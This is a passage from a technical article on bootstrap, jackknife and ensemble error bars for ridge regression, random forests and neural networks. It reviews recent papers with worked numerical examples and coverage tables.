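*A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) shows this with a single coefficient. Let s be the average squared input and λ the ridge penalty. The ridge estimate averages s/(s + λ) times the true coefficient, or half of it when s and λ are both 1. But s varies between bootstrap samples. If it were 0.5 in half of them and 1.5 in the other half, the factor would be 0.33 or 0.60, which averages 0.47 instead of 0.50. This variation in the inputs alone makes the refits more biased towards zero than the original fit.

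Clarté and colleagues derived the errors of the resampling methods for ridge and logistic regression at any ratio of n to p. The variance of the refits is the average squared length of a refit's coefficient vector minus the average dot product between the vectors of two refits. *Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression* (2024) derives the corresponding correlation between refits on subsets and shows how to estimate it from the data to choose the best subset size for averaging refits.

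With a very weak penalty, the true variance and the bootstrap's estimates of it all peak where n is close to p. At that point the model has just enough parameters to fit every label exactly, and small changes in the data cause large swings in the coefficients. A stronger penalty flattens the peak. The test error of neural networks can have a similar peak, in a pattern known as double descent.

When n > p, Clarté and colleagues find, as El Karoui and Purdom did, that the pairs bootstrap overestimates the variance and the residual bootstrap underestimates it. Clarté and colleagues' summary of earlier work reverses these two directions. When p > n, both bootstraps underestimate the variance. The residual bootstrap fails completely when the penalty is weak, because the model fits every label exactly, so all the residuals are zero and every refit is the same.

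The pairs bootstrap's error is easiest to see when p is far larger than n. Random input vectors are then almost perpendicular, so each point adds its own piece to the coefficient vector. A new dataset would replace every piece, but a bootstrap sample only removes some of them, since drawing a point twice adds nothing if the model already fits its label exactly. Each piece is present with probability 0.632, so its bootstrap variance is 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.23 times the square of its size. The true variance is the full square, so the bootstrap standard error is less than half of what it should be. The jackknife removes each piece once and adds up the squares, which gives the right answer in this limit. That fits Clarté and colleagues' finding that the jackknife and subsampling come closer to the true variance than the pairs bootstrap when p is above n.

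Choosing the penalty that gives the best predictions makes the bootstrap underestimate the variance by less, but does not fix the problem. In this setting the best λ is 1, so a point drawn w times contributes in proportion to w/(w + 1). The same calculation then gives a bootstrap variance that is 34% of the true variance, up from 23%. More data does not close this gap if p grows in proportion to the sample size.

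Even the correct variance would be a poor error bar here. Suppose there are ten parameters per data point and the noise is as strong as the signal. The data carry almost no information about most directions in coefficient space, and ridge regression sets the coefficients near zero in those directions for every dataset. The estimates therefore hardly vary but are far from the truth. By the same approximation, the variance across datasets makes up only about 5% of the mean squared error, and the rest is bias. Clarté and colleagues compared the resampling estimates with the Bayesian posterior variance, which includes the uncertainty about those directions because its prior is the true distribution of the coefficients. With the best penalty and few data points per parameter, every resampling method underestimated the posterior variance.

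## Random forests: error bars from the model's own resamples

A random forest fits many decision trees, each to its own bootstrap sample of the training data, and averages their predictions, whereas a regression analyst discards the bootstrap refits after computing an error bar. Each tree splits its sample repeatedly with yes-or-no questions about the input variables, such as whether a car weighs more than 3,000 pounds. For a new input, it predicts the average label of the training points in the same final group, or leaf. The variable for each split is usually chosen from only a few randomly selected ones.

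Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, means averaging models refitted to bootstrap resamples. A small change in the data can alter a decision tree's early splits and everything below them, and averaging removes much of this instability. Bagging has almost no effect on a mean or a straight-line fit.

The trees already show how the predictions change with the data, so an analyst can get an error bar without further refits. But a forest has several spreads, and they measure different things.

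### Tree spread, standard error and prediction error

Suppose a forest of 1,000 trees predicts that a certain car will get 30 miles per gallon (mpg). The individual trees' predictions for that car have a standard deviation of 3 mpg. If the analyst collected new datasets of the same size and grew a very large forest on each, the forests' predictions for the car would have a standard deviation of 1 mpg. Cars that match in every recorded input still differ in mileage, with a standard deviation of 2.5 mpg.

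| Quantity | Variance | Standard deviation (mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between trees | 9 | 3.0 |
| Standard error of the forest's average | 1 + 9/1,000 = 1.009 | 1.0 |
| Error on a new car, ignoring bias | 1.009 + 6.25 = 7.26 | 2.7 |

The spread between trees measures how unstable a single tree is. A confidence interval uses the standard error, and a prediction interval uses the last row.

A tempting mistake is to divide the spread by the square root of the number of trees, as if the trees were independent measurements. That gives 3/√1,000, or 0.09 mpg, which is about a tenth of the correct standard error. All the trees come from one dataset, so their errors are correlated, as with benchmark questions from a shared source, and the formula behind the design effect applies. If v is the variance of one tree's prediction over new datasets and new random draws, and ρ is the correlation between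 two trees in the same forest, then a forest of B trees has variance

$$\rho v+\frac{(1-\rho)v}{B}.$$

In the example, v is 10 and ρ is 0.1. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) proves an exact version of this formula for fixed inputs. It traces the part that never shrinks to two causes: different trees reuse the same labels, and they find similar splits. The second cause remains even if no two trees share a data point.

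Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, trained a forest on the mileage of 314 cars and plotted standard errors as error bars for its predictions on 78 others. Many of the bars did not reach the car's actual mileage, which is expected because the bars leave out the noise in a new observation. For the 1982 Dodge Rampage, which is part car and part truck, the prediction was almost exactly right, but its standard error was 2 mpg.

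### The infinitesimal jackknife

To estimate the standard error, Wager and colleagues use a formula that Efron had developed for bagging. Instead of removing one data point at a time, the infinitesimal jackknife changes each point's weight by a tiny amount, and for a bagged model the effect of that change can be read off the existing trees. Let N_i be the number of times that point i appears in a tree's bootstrap sample, and let t(x) be that tree's prediction for input x. Then

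$$\hat V_{\text{IJ}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(N_i,\,t(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where the covariance is taken over the trees. If trees that drew a certain car three times predict a higher mileage than trees that missed it, the forest's prediction depends on that car, and a new dataset without it would give a different answer. The formula adds up these dependences over all the points.

When each "tree" is just the mean of its bootstrap sample, the covariance for point i is its value minus the overall mean, divided by n. The ten commercial timings have a mean of 9.21 minutes, so the timing of 10.62 has a covariance of 0.14 and the timing of 6.95 has one of −0.23. The ten squared covariances add up to 0.176. The formula therefore gives a standard error of √0.176 = 0.419, exactly what the bootstrap would give without simulation noise.

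The jackknife-after-bootstrap is a closely related method. For each training point, it takes the average prediction of the trees whose resamples omit that point, about 37% of the trees, and subtracts the average prediction of all the trees. It then puts these differences into the usual jackknife formula.

### Why too few trees inflate the error bar

With a limited number of trees, each covariance is a noisy estimate. The noise has a variance of about v̂/B, where v̂ is the variance between the trees. Squaring turns noise in either direction into a positive amount, and the formula adds up n of these amounts, so the estimated variance is too large by about

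$$\frac{n\hat v}{B}.$$

In the mileage example with 1,000 training cars and 1,000 trees, the excess is 1,000 × 9/1,000 = 9. The true variance is 1, so the formula would return about 10, giving a standard error of 3.2 instead of 1.0. Even with 10,000 trees, the estimated standard error would be 1.4.

Since v̂ is easy to compute, Wager and colleagues subtract the excess. This correction reduces the number of trees needed to keep the excess small from order n^1.5 to order n. The jackknife-after-bootstrap has the same problem, with an excess 1.7 times as large.

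The correction is right on average, but the corrected estimate is still noisy. Their approximation for the variance of this noise implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 with 1,000 trees in the example, where the true value is 1. With 250 trees, the standard deviation is about 1.7, and roughly a quarter of the corrected variance estimates would be negative.

Both problems have appeared in later tests. *Conditional Distribution Estimation for Functional Responses with Random Forests* (2026) estimates the variance by comparing the averages of small groups of trees, which also overstates the variance when the groups are small. Subtracting the excess regularly produced negative variance estimates. Leaving some of it in widened the intervals, which offset part of the forest's bias.

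*Cure-Fraction Random Survival Forests* (2026) tests the corrected infinitesimal jackknife on a forest for survival data in which some patients are cured. Each tree used about half of the 1,000 observations. The third column gives coverage of the forest's average prediction over datasets, and the last column gives coverage of the true value.

| Trees | Average standard error ÷ true standard deviation | Coverage of the forest's average | Coverage of the truth |
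|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.955 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.987 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.009 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 | 1.008 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

With 250 trees, the average standard error is only 4.5% too small, yet a nominal 95% interval misses the true value a quarter of the time. The correction removed about 95% of the raw variance, so the remainder varied a lot between datasets. Intervals that are far too narrow lose more coverage than intervals that are far too wide gain. The gap between the last two columns comes from bias, as the forest's estimates were too low by nearly one standard deviation regardless of the number of trees.

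### What the experiments found

Even with unlimited trees, the two estimators err in opposite directions. A forest's variance comes partly from the effects of individual training points and partly from the effects of combinations of points. The infinitesimal jackknife counts only the individual effects, so its estimate tends to be too low. The jackknife counts the effects of pairs twice and of triples three times, so its estimate is too high. On a prostate cancer dataset of 97 patients, the infinitesimal jackknife gave a variance of 0.067 for one prediction and the jackknife gave 0.093. Wager and colleagues suggest averaging the two estimates, which gives 0.08.

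They tested this in seven simulated settings with 50 to 314 training points. The average was usually the least biased, but the infinitesimal jackknife had the smallest mean squared error in all seven because it varied less. In the setting based on the car data, its mean squared error was 0.15, compared with 0.29 for the average and 0.58 for the jackknife. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a company's account of its materials-design software, describes forest error bars that use both estimators and include the correction for a limited number of trees.

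The standard errors also helped explain why some forests predict better than others. On California house prices, the variance was lowest when four of the eight inputs were available at each split. With fewer, the individual trees became unstable, and with more, they became too similar for averaging to help much.

On a set of emails with 57 inputs, forests that offered 5, 19 or 57 inputs at each split classified 95.1%, 95.2% and 94.7% of new emails correctly. The five-input forest's predictions were stable, with almost all standard errors below 0.1, but they were biased. It often gave cautious probabilities for emails that the 19-input forest classified confidently.

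### Does the interval cover the truth?

According to *Empirical Likelihood for Random Forests and Ensembles* (2025), Wager and Athey proved in 2018 that the ratio of the infinitesimal jackknife's variance estimate to the true variance approaches one as the data grow. Peng, Mentch and Stefanski showed in 2025 that the same variance estimate can be derived from an ordinary least-squares regression.

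Results on small datasets are less encouraging. O'Connell compared the infinitesimal jackknife with a kind of parametric bootstrap that regrows the forest on 150 sets of new labels. Nominal 95% intervals had the following coverage over 200 simulated datasets:

| Data | Target | Infinitesimal jackknife | New labels and regrown forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points, 10 inputs | A new numerical label | 89.8% | 94.2% |
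| 400 points, 10 inputs | The true probability of a yes | 78.3% | 94.9% |
| 200 points, 30 inputs | A new numerical label | 89.9% | 94.5% |
| 200 points, 30 inputs | The true probability of a yes | 79.1% | 95.0% |

O'Connell attributes the shortfall to the infinitesimal jackknife leaving out the part of the variance that more trees cannot remove. This doesn't fit the paper's own definitions, under which that part is the variance of an infinitely large forest over new labels. The infinitesimal jackknife is meant to estimate the variance over whole new datasets, which includes that part. A more likely cause is that the estimator tends to ignore combinations of points, which matters most in small samples. The comparison also somewhat favors O'Connell's method, because the test inputs were slightly shifted copies of the training inputs.

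Another approach is to bootstrap the whole forest. This normally takes far too much computation, because every refit needs a new forest. RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging*, apply Lam's few-refit method. They recommend about 0.75n trees per forest for n data points, so with 4,000 points and five refits the analyst grows about 18,000 trees, including the original forest. In their simulation with five inputs, coverage approached 95% as the dataset grew, even with a single refit. Forests with too few trees gave intervals that were too wide, because the randomness of each small forest adds to the differences between refits.

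The proof applies to unusual forests, though. Each tree's sample must grow more slowly than the fourth root of n, and each leaf must contain at least a fixed share of that sample. The fourth root of 4,000 is only about 8, although the condition limits the growth rate and does not set a maximum sample size. Standard forests draw n points per tree and often have only a few points in each leaf. The interval is also for the average prediction of a tree trained on a dataset of the chosen size, which can differ from the true value.

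### Recalibrating the spread

Many users skip the standard error and take the spread between trees, or between any bootstrap refits, as the likely error of a prediction. This happens to work in the mileage example, where the spread is 3.0 mpg and the typical error is 2.7. But the spread doesn't include the noise, which here is the difference between matching cars, so it doesn't change when the noise does. If matching cars differed by only 0.5 mpg, the typical error would be 1.1 mpg and the spread would be almost three times too wide. If they differed by 5 mpg, the typical error would be 5.1 mpg and the spread would be about 40% too narrow.

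Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*, showed on synthetic and materials data that the raw standard deviation of a bootstrap ensemble is a poor estimate of the error, and that a simple adjustment improves it dramatically. The adjustment replaces each spread σ with aσ + b, using the same two constants for every prediction:

1. Split the training data into parts. Hold out each part in turn, train the ensemble on the rest, and record the spread σ and the residual R for every held-out point.
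2. Choose a and b to make those residuals as probable as possible, on the assumption that each comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation aσ + b. This means minimizing

$$\sum_j\left[\ln(a\sigma_j+b)^2+\frac{R_j^2}{(a\sigma_j+b)^2}\right].$$

3. Train the final ensemble on all the data, and report aσ + b as the error bar for each new prediction.

The first term penalizes wide error bars and the second penalizes bars that are small compared with the residuals. The residuals must come from held-out points because trees fit their own training points too closely.

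If b is zero, the best a is the root mean square of R/σ, the ratio of error to error bar. This ratio is called a z-score, and its standard deviation should be 1. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.676 for a random forest that predicts the energy needed to remove an electron from a material's surface. The raw bars were therefore about 1.5 times too wide, and a nominal 95% interval would cover 99.6% of normally distributed errors. After recalibration, the z-scores were close to a standard normal distribution for both small and large error bars. The paper describes overly wide bars as common for random forests in materials science.

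This does not always hold. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates the mass of vegetation from satellite measurements. The best of its 60 random forests had z-scores with a standard deviation of 1.65, so its nominal 95% interval would cover only about three quarters of normally distributed errors.

The same study includes a model whose error bars two constants can't repair. It was built from boosted trees, which are grown one after another to correct earlier errors, and its z-scores had a standard deviation of 1.44. If the z-scores were normally distributed, 51% of the errors would fall within one error bar, but 65.5% did, close to the ideal 68%. Most of the bars were about right, and a few errors much larger than their bars accounted for the high standard deviation. Multiplying every bar by 1.44 would make most of them too wide.

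Recalibration assumes that spread and error will have the same relation in future data as in the held-out data. Randomly held-out points share the training data's sources and range, so the fitted constants can fail on measurements from a new laboratory or on a new class of material. This problem is severe for models of atomic forces. The constants are also right only on average, so the error bars can be too narrow for one group of inputs and too wide for another.

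### Prediction intervals from refits and held-out residuals

Another way to include the noise is to estimate it separately and add it to the variation between refits. Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, do this for any regression model:

1. Refit the model on many bootstrap samples, and record how far each refit's prediction for the new input lies from the average refit. These deviations represent the model variance.
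2. For each refit, compute residuals on the points that its bootstrap sample left out, with an adjustment to avoid counting the model variance twice.
3. Add the deviations to the residuals, take percentiles of the sums, and place them around the original model's prediction.

The held-out residuals are somewhat too large, because each refit learns from only 63.2% of the distinct points. The training residuals are too small. Mougan and Nielsen blend the two, giving the held-out residuals a weight of

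$$w=\frac{0.632}{1-0.368\,r}.$$

Here r is the overfitting rate, which is 0 when held-out errors are no larger than training errors and 1 when held-out errors are as large as if the inputs carried no information about the labels. At r = 0.5 the weight on held-out residuals is 0.77, and at r = 1 the method uses only those residuals.

They tested the intervals on eight public datasets with 517 to 45,730 points, at nominal levels from 75% to 99%. The table gives the average gap between nominal and actual coverage, in percentage points. The older method, by Kumar and Srivastava, uses training residuals, and the jackknife+ uses leave-one-out residuals.

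| Model | Training residuals | Jackknife+ | Mougan and Nielsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Boosted trees | 20.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Single decision tree | 20.7 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Training residuals are adequate for a linear model with few inputs but useless for a tree that nearly memorizes its data. The difference between the other two methods was statistically significant only for the single tree. These intervals all use the same noise estimate for every input, so they will be too narrow where the labels are noisier than average.

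### An alarm for a deteriorating model

A company that uses a model to predict house prices may not learn the true prices for months. It can still compute prediction intervals for the new houses, and if the intervals widen, the model may be getting worse. The usual alternative is a statistical test of whether the inputs have changed, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but inputs can change without harming the predictions. Mougan and Nielsen took three inputs of a house-price model, one of which was random noise, and shifted them by five standard deviations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged all three. They also fitted a second model to predict the uncertainty, and that model depended mainly on living area and basement area and hardly at all on the noise.

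For a broader test, they sorted each of the eight datasets by one input, trained a model on the middle third, and moved a window of 50 points across the whole range. They put each alarm and the model's actual squared error on a common scale and measured how closely the alarm followed the error. The bootstrap alarm followed it most closely for five of six kinds of model, though most of the margins were small compared with the variation between datasets. For decision trees, for example, its average discrepancy was 0.49, against 0.52 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

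Random forests were the exception, with a discrepancy of 0.74 for the bootstrap alarm and 0.50 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Mougan and Nielsen call the two methods on par here, which is generous to the alarm. The alarm probably did worse because it depends on variation between refits, and averaging the trees removes most of that variation. Trees also cannot extrapolate. A house larger than any in the training data falls into the same leaf as the largest ones, so its predicted price stops rising with size. Every refit makes the same mistake, so the variation between refits stays as small as at the edge of the data.

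## Neural networks: resampled data against random starting points

Two neural networks trained on the same data usually give different predictions. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and different random choices lead to different solutions that fit the data about equally well. A least-squares line has one best fit, so bootstrap refits of it differ only because their data differ. Refits of a network also differ because of the new random choices, and a plain bootstrap does not separate the two sources of variation.

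Most people who want error bars on a network train a deep ensemble instead of resampling the data. A deep ensemble is a set of networks fitted to the same full dataset with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes all the random choices in a training run. They average the networks' predictions and treat the disagreement as the error bar.

### What averaging removes

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, split the error of network i at a given input into two parts:

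$$\hat f_i=f+\varepsilon_{\text{data}}+\varepsilon_{\text{train},i}$$

Here f is the true value. The data part comes from having drawn this dataset instead of another, so every network in the ensemble shares it. The training part comes from the seed and differs from network to network. If the two are independent, the average of M networks has variance

$$\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{M}.$$

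Averaging enough networks removes the training part but leaves the data part unchanged. The ensemble's spread doesn't measure the data part either, because an error shared by all the networks doesn't make their predictions differ. Two ensembles of 1,000 networks each, trained on the same data, would give almost identical predictions, and both could be far from the truth. Random forests follow the same formula, but their trees train on different bootstrap samples, so the infinitesimal jackknife can estimate the data part from a forest.

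Deep ensembles still give reasonable intervals in some cases, partly by accident. Their implied confidence interval uses the full spread between networks as the standard error of the average, without dividing by √M, where M is the number of networks. This overstates the contribution of training variance, which partly makes up for leaving out data variance. The two errors cancel when the data variance is 1 − 2/M times the training variance, or 0.6 times for five networks.

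Sluijterman and colleagues measured both variances on simulated data. They fitted a random forest to a real dataset and treated it as the truth, fitted a second forest to the squared residuals to get the noise at each input, and generated new labels from the two. Then they trained 50 networks on one set of labels and 50 more on a fresh set each. Their variances imply the following for an ensemble of five:

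| Simulated dataset | Data variance ÷ training variance | Deep ensemble's variance ÷ correct variance |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Concrete strength | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Robot arm | 0.59 | 1.01 |

The deep ensemble's intervals would be about 19% too narrow on the concrete data and the right width on the robot arm data, though the method does not guarantee the right width.

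### Why deep ensembles dropped the bootstrap

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. For numerical labels, each network outputs a prediction and an estimate of the noise, and they recommended five networks by default. They considered training the networks on bootstrap samples, which give random forests much of their variety. They argued that resampling is a good way to create variety when the fitting procedure has no randomness of its own, as when fitting a straight line. Networks already have plenty of randomness, and resampling leaves each one with only about 63% of the distinct examples to train on.

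Resampling can make networks substantially worse because they keep improving with more data. In the Chinchilla law, with a data exponent of 0.366, training on 63.2% as much text raises the part of the loss due to finite data by 18%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse, so they trained every network on all the data. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that ensembles trained on bootstrap samples did worse in every experiment, even though their members should have been more varied. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) describes a similar drop in performance on Atari games when each network had a 0.75 probability of being allowed to use any given piece of experience. That test also shrank the effective batch size, so the cause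 is harder to identify.

In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) found that bootstrapped ensembles gave no benefit over simpler baselines, even after they adjusted for the roughly 37% of training examples missing from each resample. They concluded that resampling the data may not be an important source of uncertainty in deep learning.

I think that conclusion goes further than the evidence does.

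Accuracy tests measure whether training networks on resampled data produces a better model, which the classical bootstrap was not designed to do. An analyst could predict with networks trained on all the data and use the resampled ones only for the error bar, but would have to train both sets.

Another objection applies to all ensembles. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that one larger network can match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and its robustness to distribution shift. Variety among an ensemble's members contributed little to the quality of its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. These findings concern the quality of predicted probabilities, and a single network still gives no direct measure of how much its prediction would change with new training data.

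### Where resampling helps

Most of these comparisons scored predictions one input at a time, which hides a difference that matters for decisions. Suppose every network in one ensemble gives a new drug a 50% chance of working, while in another ensemble half the networks give it a 100% chance and half give it 0%. Both ensembles predict 50% for a single patient. For two similar patients, the first ensemble predicts a 25% chance that the drug works for both, and the second predicts 50%. Trying the drug on one patient would be very informative only under the second ensemble.

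Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues scored such joint predictions in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022). They argued that Nixon and colleagues had used small ensembles and clean data, and had scored each input separately. They compared ordinary deep ensembles with two variants. One adds to each network a prior function, which is a fixed random network whose output the trained part has to compensate for. Where there is little data to correct them, the different prior functions keep the members' predictions different. The other variant also resamples the data, giving each example a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability.

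On artificial classification problems, all the ensembles did about equally well on single inputs, but prior functions helped a lot on joint predictions. Resampling added nothing further when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, but it helped when they had to use the same settings for all of them.

Resampling also helped when the labels were noisier for some inputs than for others. When the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels in one class, resampling improved joint predictions but not single ones. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, by giving a quarter of the images in five classes a random label from the other five. With ten networks, keeping each example with probability 0.75 or 0.9 clearly improved joint predictions, and 0.9 improved single ones too. Without the added label noise, averaged over training sets of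 10, 100, 1,000 and 50,000 images, resampling gave no advantage over well-tuned prior functions, and keeping only half the examples hurt performance.

Linear regression shows why uneven noise matters. An ordinary deep ensemble has no spread in this setting, since every member finds the same best fit. With prior functions alone, the spread in a given direction of the inputs shrinks roughly as 1/(1 + Tγ), where T is the number of data points and γ is the signal-to-noise ratio in that direction. The correct standard deviation shrinks as 1/√(1 + Tγ). If Tγ is 99 in one direction and 9,999 in another, the correct standard deviations differ by a factor of 10, but the ensemble's differ by a factor of 100. Rescaling the prior functions can correct the spread in one direction but not both. When γ is the same in every direction, a single scale corrects the spread in all of them, and resampling is unnecessary.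 Adding noise of the right size to each member's labels, a form of parametric bootstrap, gives the correct spread in every direction.

### Which part is larger

Sluijterman and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, using simulated labels for a large protein dataset. Below 5,000 examples, most of a network's variance came from the choice of training data. That part was still significant with many more examples, because it shrank at a rate closer to 1/√N than to the 1/N that classical theory predicts for N examples.

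Jain and Bates (2025) found the opposite balance in a newer test, reported in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They measured disagreement between classifiers as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives 90% to the first while another gives 90% to the second. Their average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the measure is 0.53 bits. If both networks predict an even split, the measure is zero. For two classes and small differences between predictions, the measure is proportional to the variance of the predicted probability.

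They created several reweighted versions of each dataset, trained an ensemble on every version, and separated the disagreement between versions from the disagreement between seeds. With ten versions and ten seeds this took 110 networks per task, including an ordinary deep ensemble for comparison. The seeds accounted for more of the disagreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Seeds per version | Data part ÷ training part, as reported | After removing leftover seed noise |
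|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The last column approximately corrects the reported ratio for leftover seed variance. The variance of an average over ten seeds still includes a tenth of the seed variance, which gets counted as variance between datasets, so the reported ratio is about 0.1 too high, or 0.25 with four seeds. The correction strengthens Jain and Bates's finding, unless their calculation already allows for this.

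They suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. That is good advice for someone with one network, but an ensemble of five has already cut the uncertainty from training to 0.2 on the table's scale, which is less than the uncertainty from the data on three of the four tasks.

Their method of resampling may also understate the data part. They gave every example a random positive weight, because ordinary resampling leaves some examples out. But these weights may have little effect on a model that fits every label exactly. In least squares with more parameters than data, the fit with the smallest coefficients is the same for any positive weights, so this bootstrap would show no data uncertainty. Large image classifiers often come close to fitting all their training labels, and CIFAR-10 has the lowest ratio in the table.

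Label noise probably explains some of the disagreement between the two studies. The protein labels were noisy numbers, whereas most photographs have a clear correct class. This explanation fits the results on joint predictions, where resampling helped once the labels of some classes became unreliable.

### Measured coverage

To add the data part without training whole ensembles repeatedly, Sluijterman and colleagues use a shortened parametric bootstrap:

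1. Train five networks on all the data with different seeds, and save a copy of each when 70% of its training is complete.
2. Generate new labels from each finished network, using its own predictions and noise estimates.
3. Return each network to its saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training on the new labels.
4. Estimate the data variance from the squared differences between each network and its retrained version, and the training variance from the spread of the original five.

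The interval is the average prediction plus or minus a multiple of the square root of σ²_data + σ²_train/5, with the multiple taken from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Restarting late should leave each network near its original solution, so the difference reflects only the new labels. Refits that start near the finished fit can also barely move, as in the Chinchilla case, but here they moved far enough. The estimated data variance was within about 10% of the true one on three of the four datasets in the first table, and 60% too large on the fourth, the robot arm.

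The researchers then measured coverage separately at each test input, over 100 simulated versions of each of eight datasets. The table shows the root-mean-square difference, in percentage points, between the measured coverage of nominal 80% confidence intervals and 80%.

| Simulated dataset | Shortened bootstrap | Deep ensemble | Ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 28 | 33 | 42 |
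| Concrete strength | 16 | 29 | 57 |
| Energy use of buildings | 20 | 26 | 61 |
| Robot arm | 9 | 8 | 79 |
| Naval engines | 14 | 19 | 77 |
| Power plant output | 29 | 35 | 57 |
| Yacht resistance | 33 | 37 | 47 |
| Wine quality | 9 | 16 | 29 |

The deep ensemble was slightly better only on the robot arm, where the two mistakes in its interval cancel. The choice of method mattered less for prediction intervals, because label noise makes up most of their width. On the concrete data, the distances were 9 points for the shortened bootstrap and 12 for the deep ensemble.

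The last column is hard to believe. A distance of 79 points means the ordinary bootstrap's intervals almost never contained the truth on the robot-arm data, yet they were only about 14% narrower than the deep ensemble's. The resampled networks' prediction errors were often about 20% larger, which is far too little to explain such low coverage. A fault in the comparison seems more likely than a failure of resampling.

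Even the best method was far from 80% on several datasets. At some inputs all the networks had the same bias, which the spread between them can't reveal. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that the intervals also can't be trusted in regions with little training data.

A method from particle physics is meant to make this kind of bias measurable. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, estimate density ratios, which are how many times more likely an observation is under one process than under another. They train M networks on bootstrap samples, then use separate data to fit a weight for each network, so that the logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of the networks' outputs. They compute the interval by applying the sandwich formula to the fitted weights. The formula treats the networks as fixed, so the interval does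 not use the spread between them. Randomness in their training therefore counts as misspecification, which a larger ensemble reduces by making the weighted sum more flexible.

Benevedes and Thaler tested this on two bell curves with a known ratio, using 25,000 points from each. They trained ten ensembles of each size and fitted each ensemble's weights to 300 new datasets. The intervals covered the true value too rarely when ensembles had few networks, but coverage was close to nominal with 16. Benevedes and Thaler attribute the shortfall to misspecification, which is consistent with it shrinking as networks were added. Adding networks does not always help, though, because the formula assumes far more data than weights.

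On simulated sprays of particles from quarks and gluons, the method needed 32 networks to estimate the share of quarks with correct coverage. Splitting the training set into 32 separate parts of about 600 sprays each gave worse coverage than using bootstrap samples, probably because each network was poorly trained. Averaging the same kind of networks with equal weights and ignoring errors in the ratio gave biased estimates and intervals that were too narrow.

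### Two hundred networks that hardly differed

*Modeling Sampling Distributions of Test Statistics with Autograd* (Al Kadhim and Prosper, 2024) describes a network that learns the probability distribution of a statistic measuring how well an epidemic model fits the data. The spread across 200 networks trained on bootstrap samples was much smaller than the error bars from two other methods. The researchers suggest several possible reasons: too little training, dependence between data points, an estimate that doesn't change smoothly with the data, and too many parameters for the data.

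Dependence between rows looks like the strongest candidate. The training set has 100,000 rows, but they come from only 250 settings of the epidemic model, with 400 simulated epidemics for each. Every row from one setting gets its label from the same 400 epidemics, so the rows share errors. A bootstrap sample of rows practically always includes all 250 settings, so the refits don't show how the results would change with different settings. The natural fix would be the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole settings. If the errors within a setting were perfectly correlated, the design effect would be 400 and the row-by-row standard error would be 20 times too small.

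The number of parameters matters only in combination with this dependence. The networks had about 490 parameters, which is very few for 100,000 independent rows but many for 250 settings. Too little training is also plausible, since these networks went through the data about 60 times, compared with about 40,000 times for the main network.

However, the comparison doesn't prove that the spread was too small. One of the rival methods used conformal inference, which sets the width of a band so that it contains a chosen share of held-out errors, including noise and misfit that a bootstrap spread leaves out. The other added random noise to the fitted weights, and the width of its band depended heavily on how much noise the researchers chose. Nobody measured the coverage of the bootstrap intervals.

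### Getting by with a few refits

The main obstacle to the bootstrap for networks is the cost of training. A thousand refits of a model that takes a day to train would take nearly three years on one machine. Lam's few-refit method was designed for this situation. With B refits it gives the interval

$$\hat\psi\pm t_B\,S,\qquad S^2=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\psi^*_b-\hat\psi\right)^2,$$

where ψ̂ is the original estimate, ψ\*_b is the estimate from refit b, and t_B is the multiplier from Student's t distribution with B degrees of freedom. It works because, in a large dataset, the original error and the B gaps between refits and original behave like B + 1 independent draws from one normal distribution. The unknown standard error then cancels from the ratio of the original error to S.

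The table gives the average width relative to an interval from unlimited refits, and the coverage in Lam's simulation with exponential data.

| Refits | Extra width | Coverage, Lam's method | Coverage, percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417% | 92% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 93% | 32% |
| 5 | 25% | 92% | 69% |
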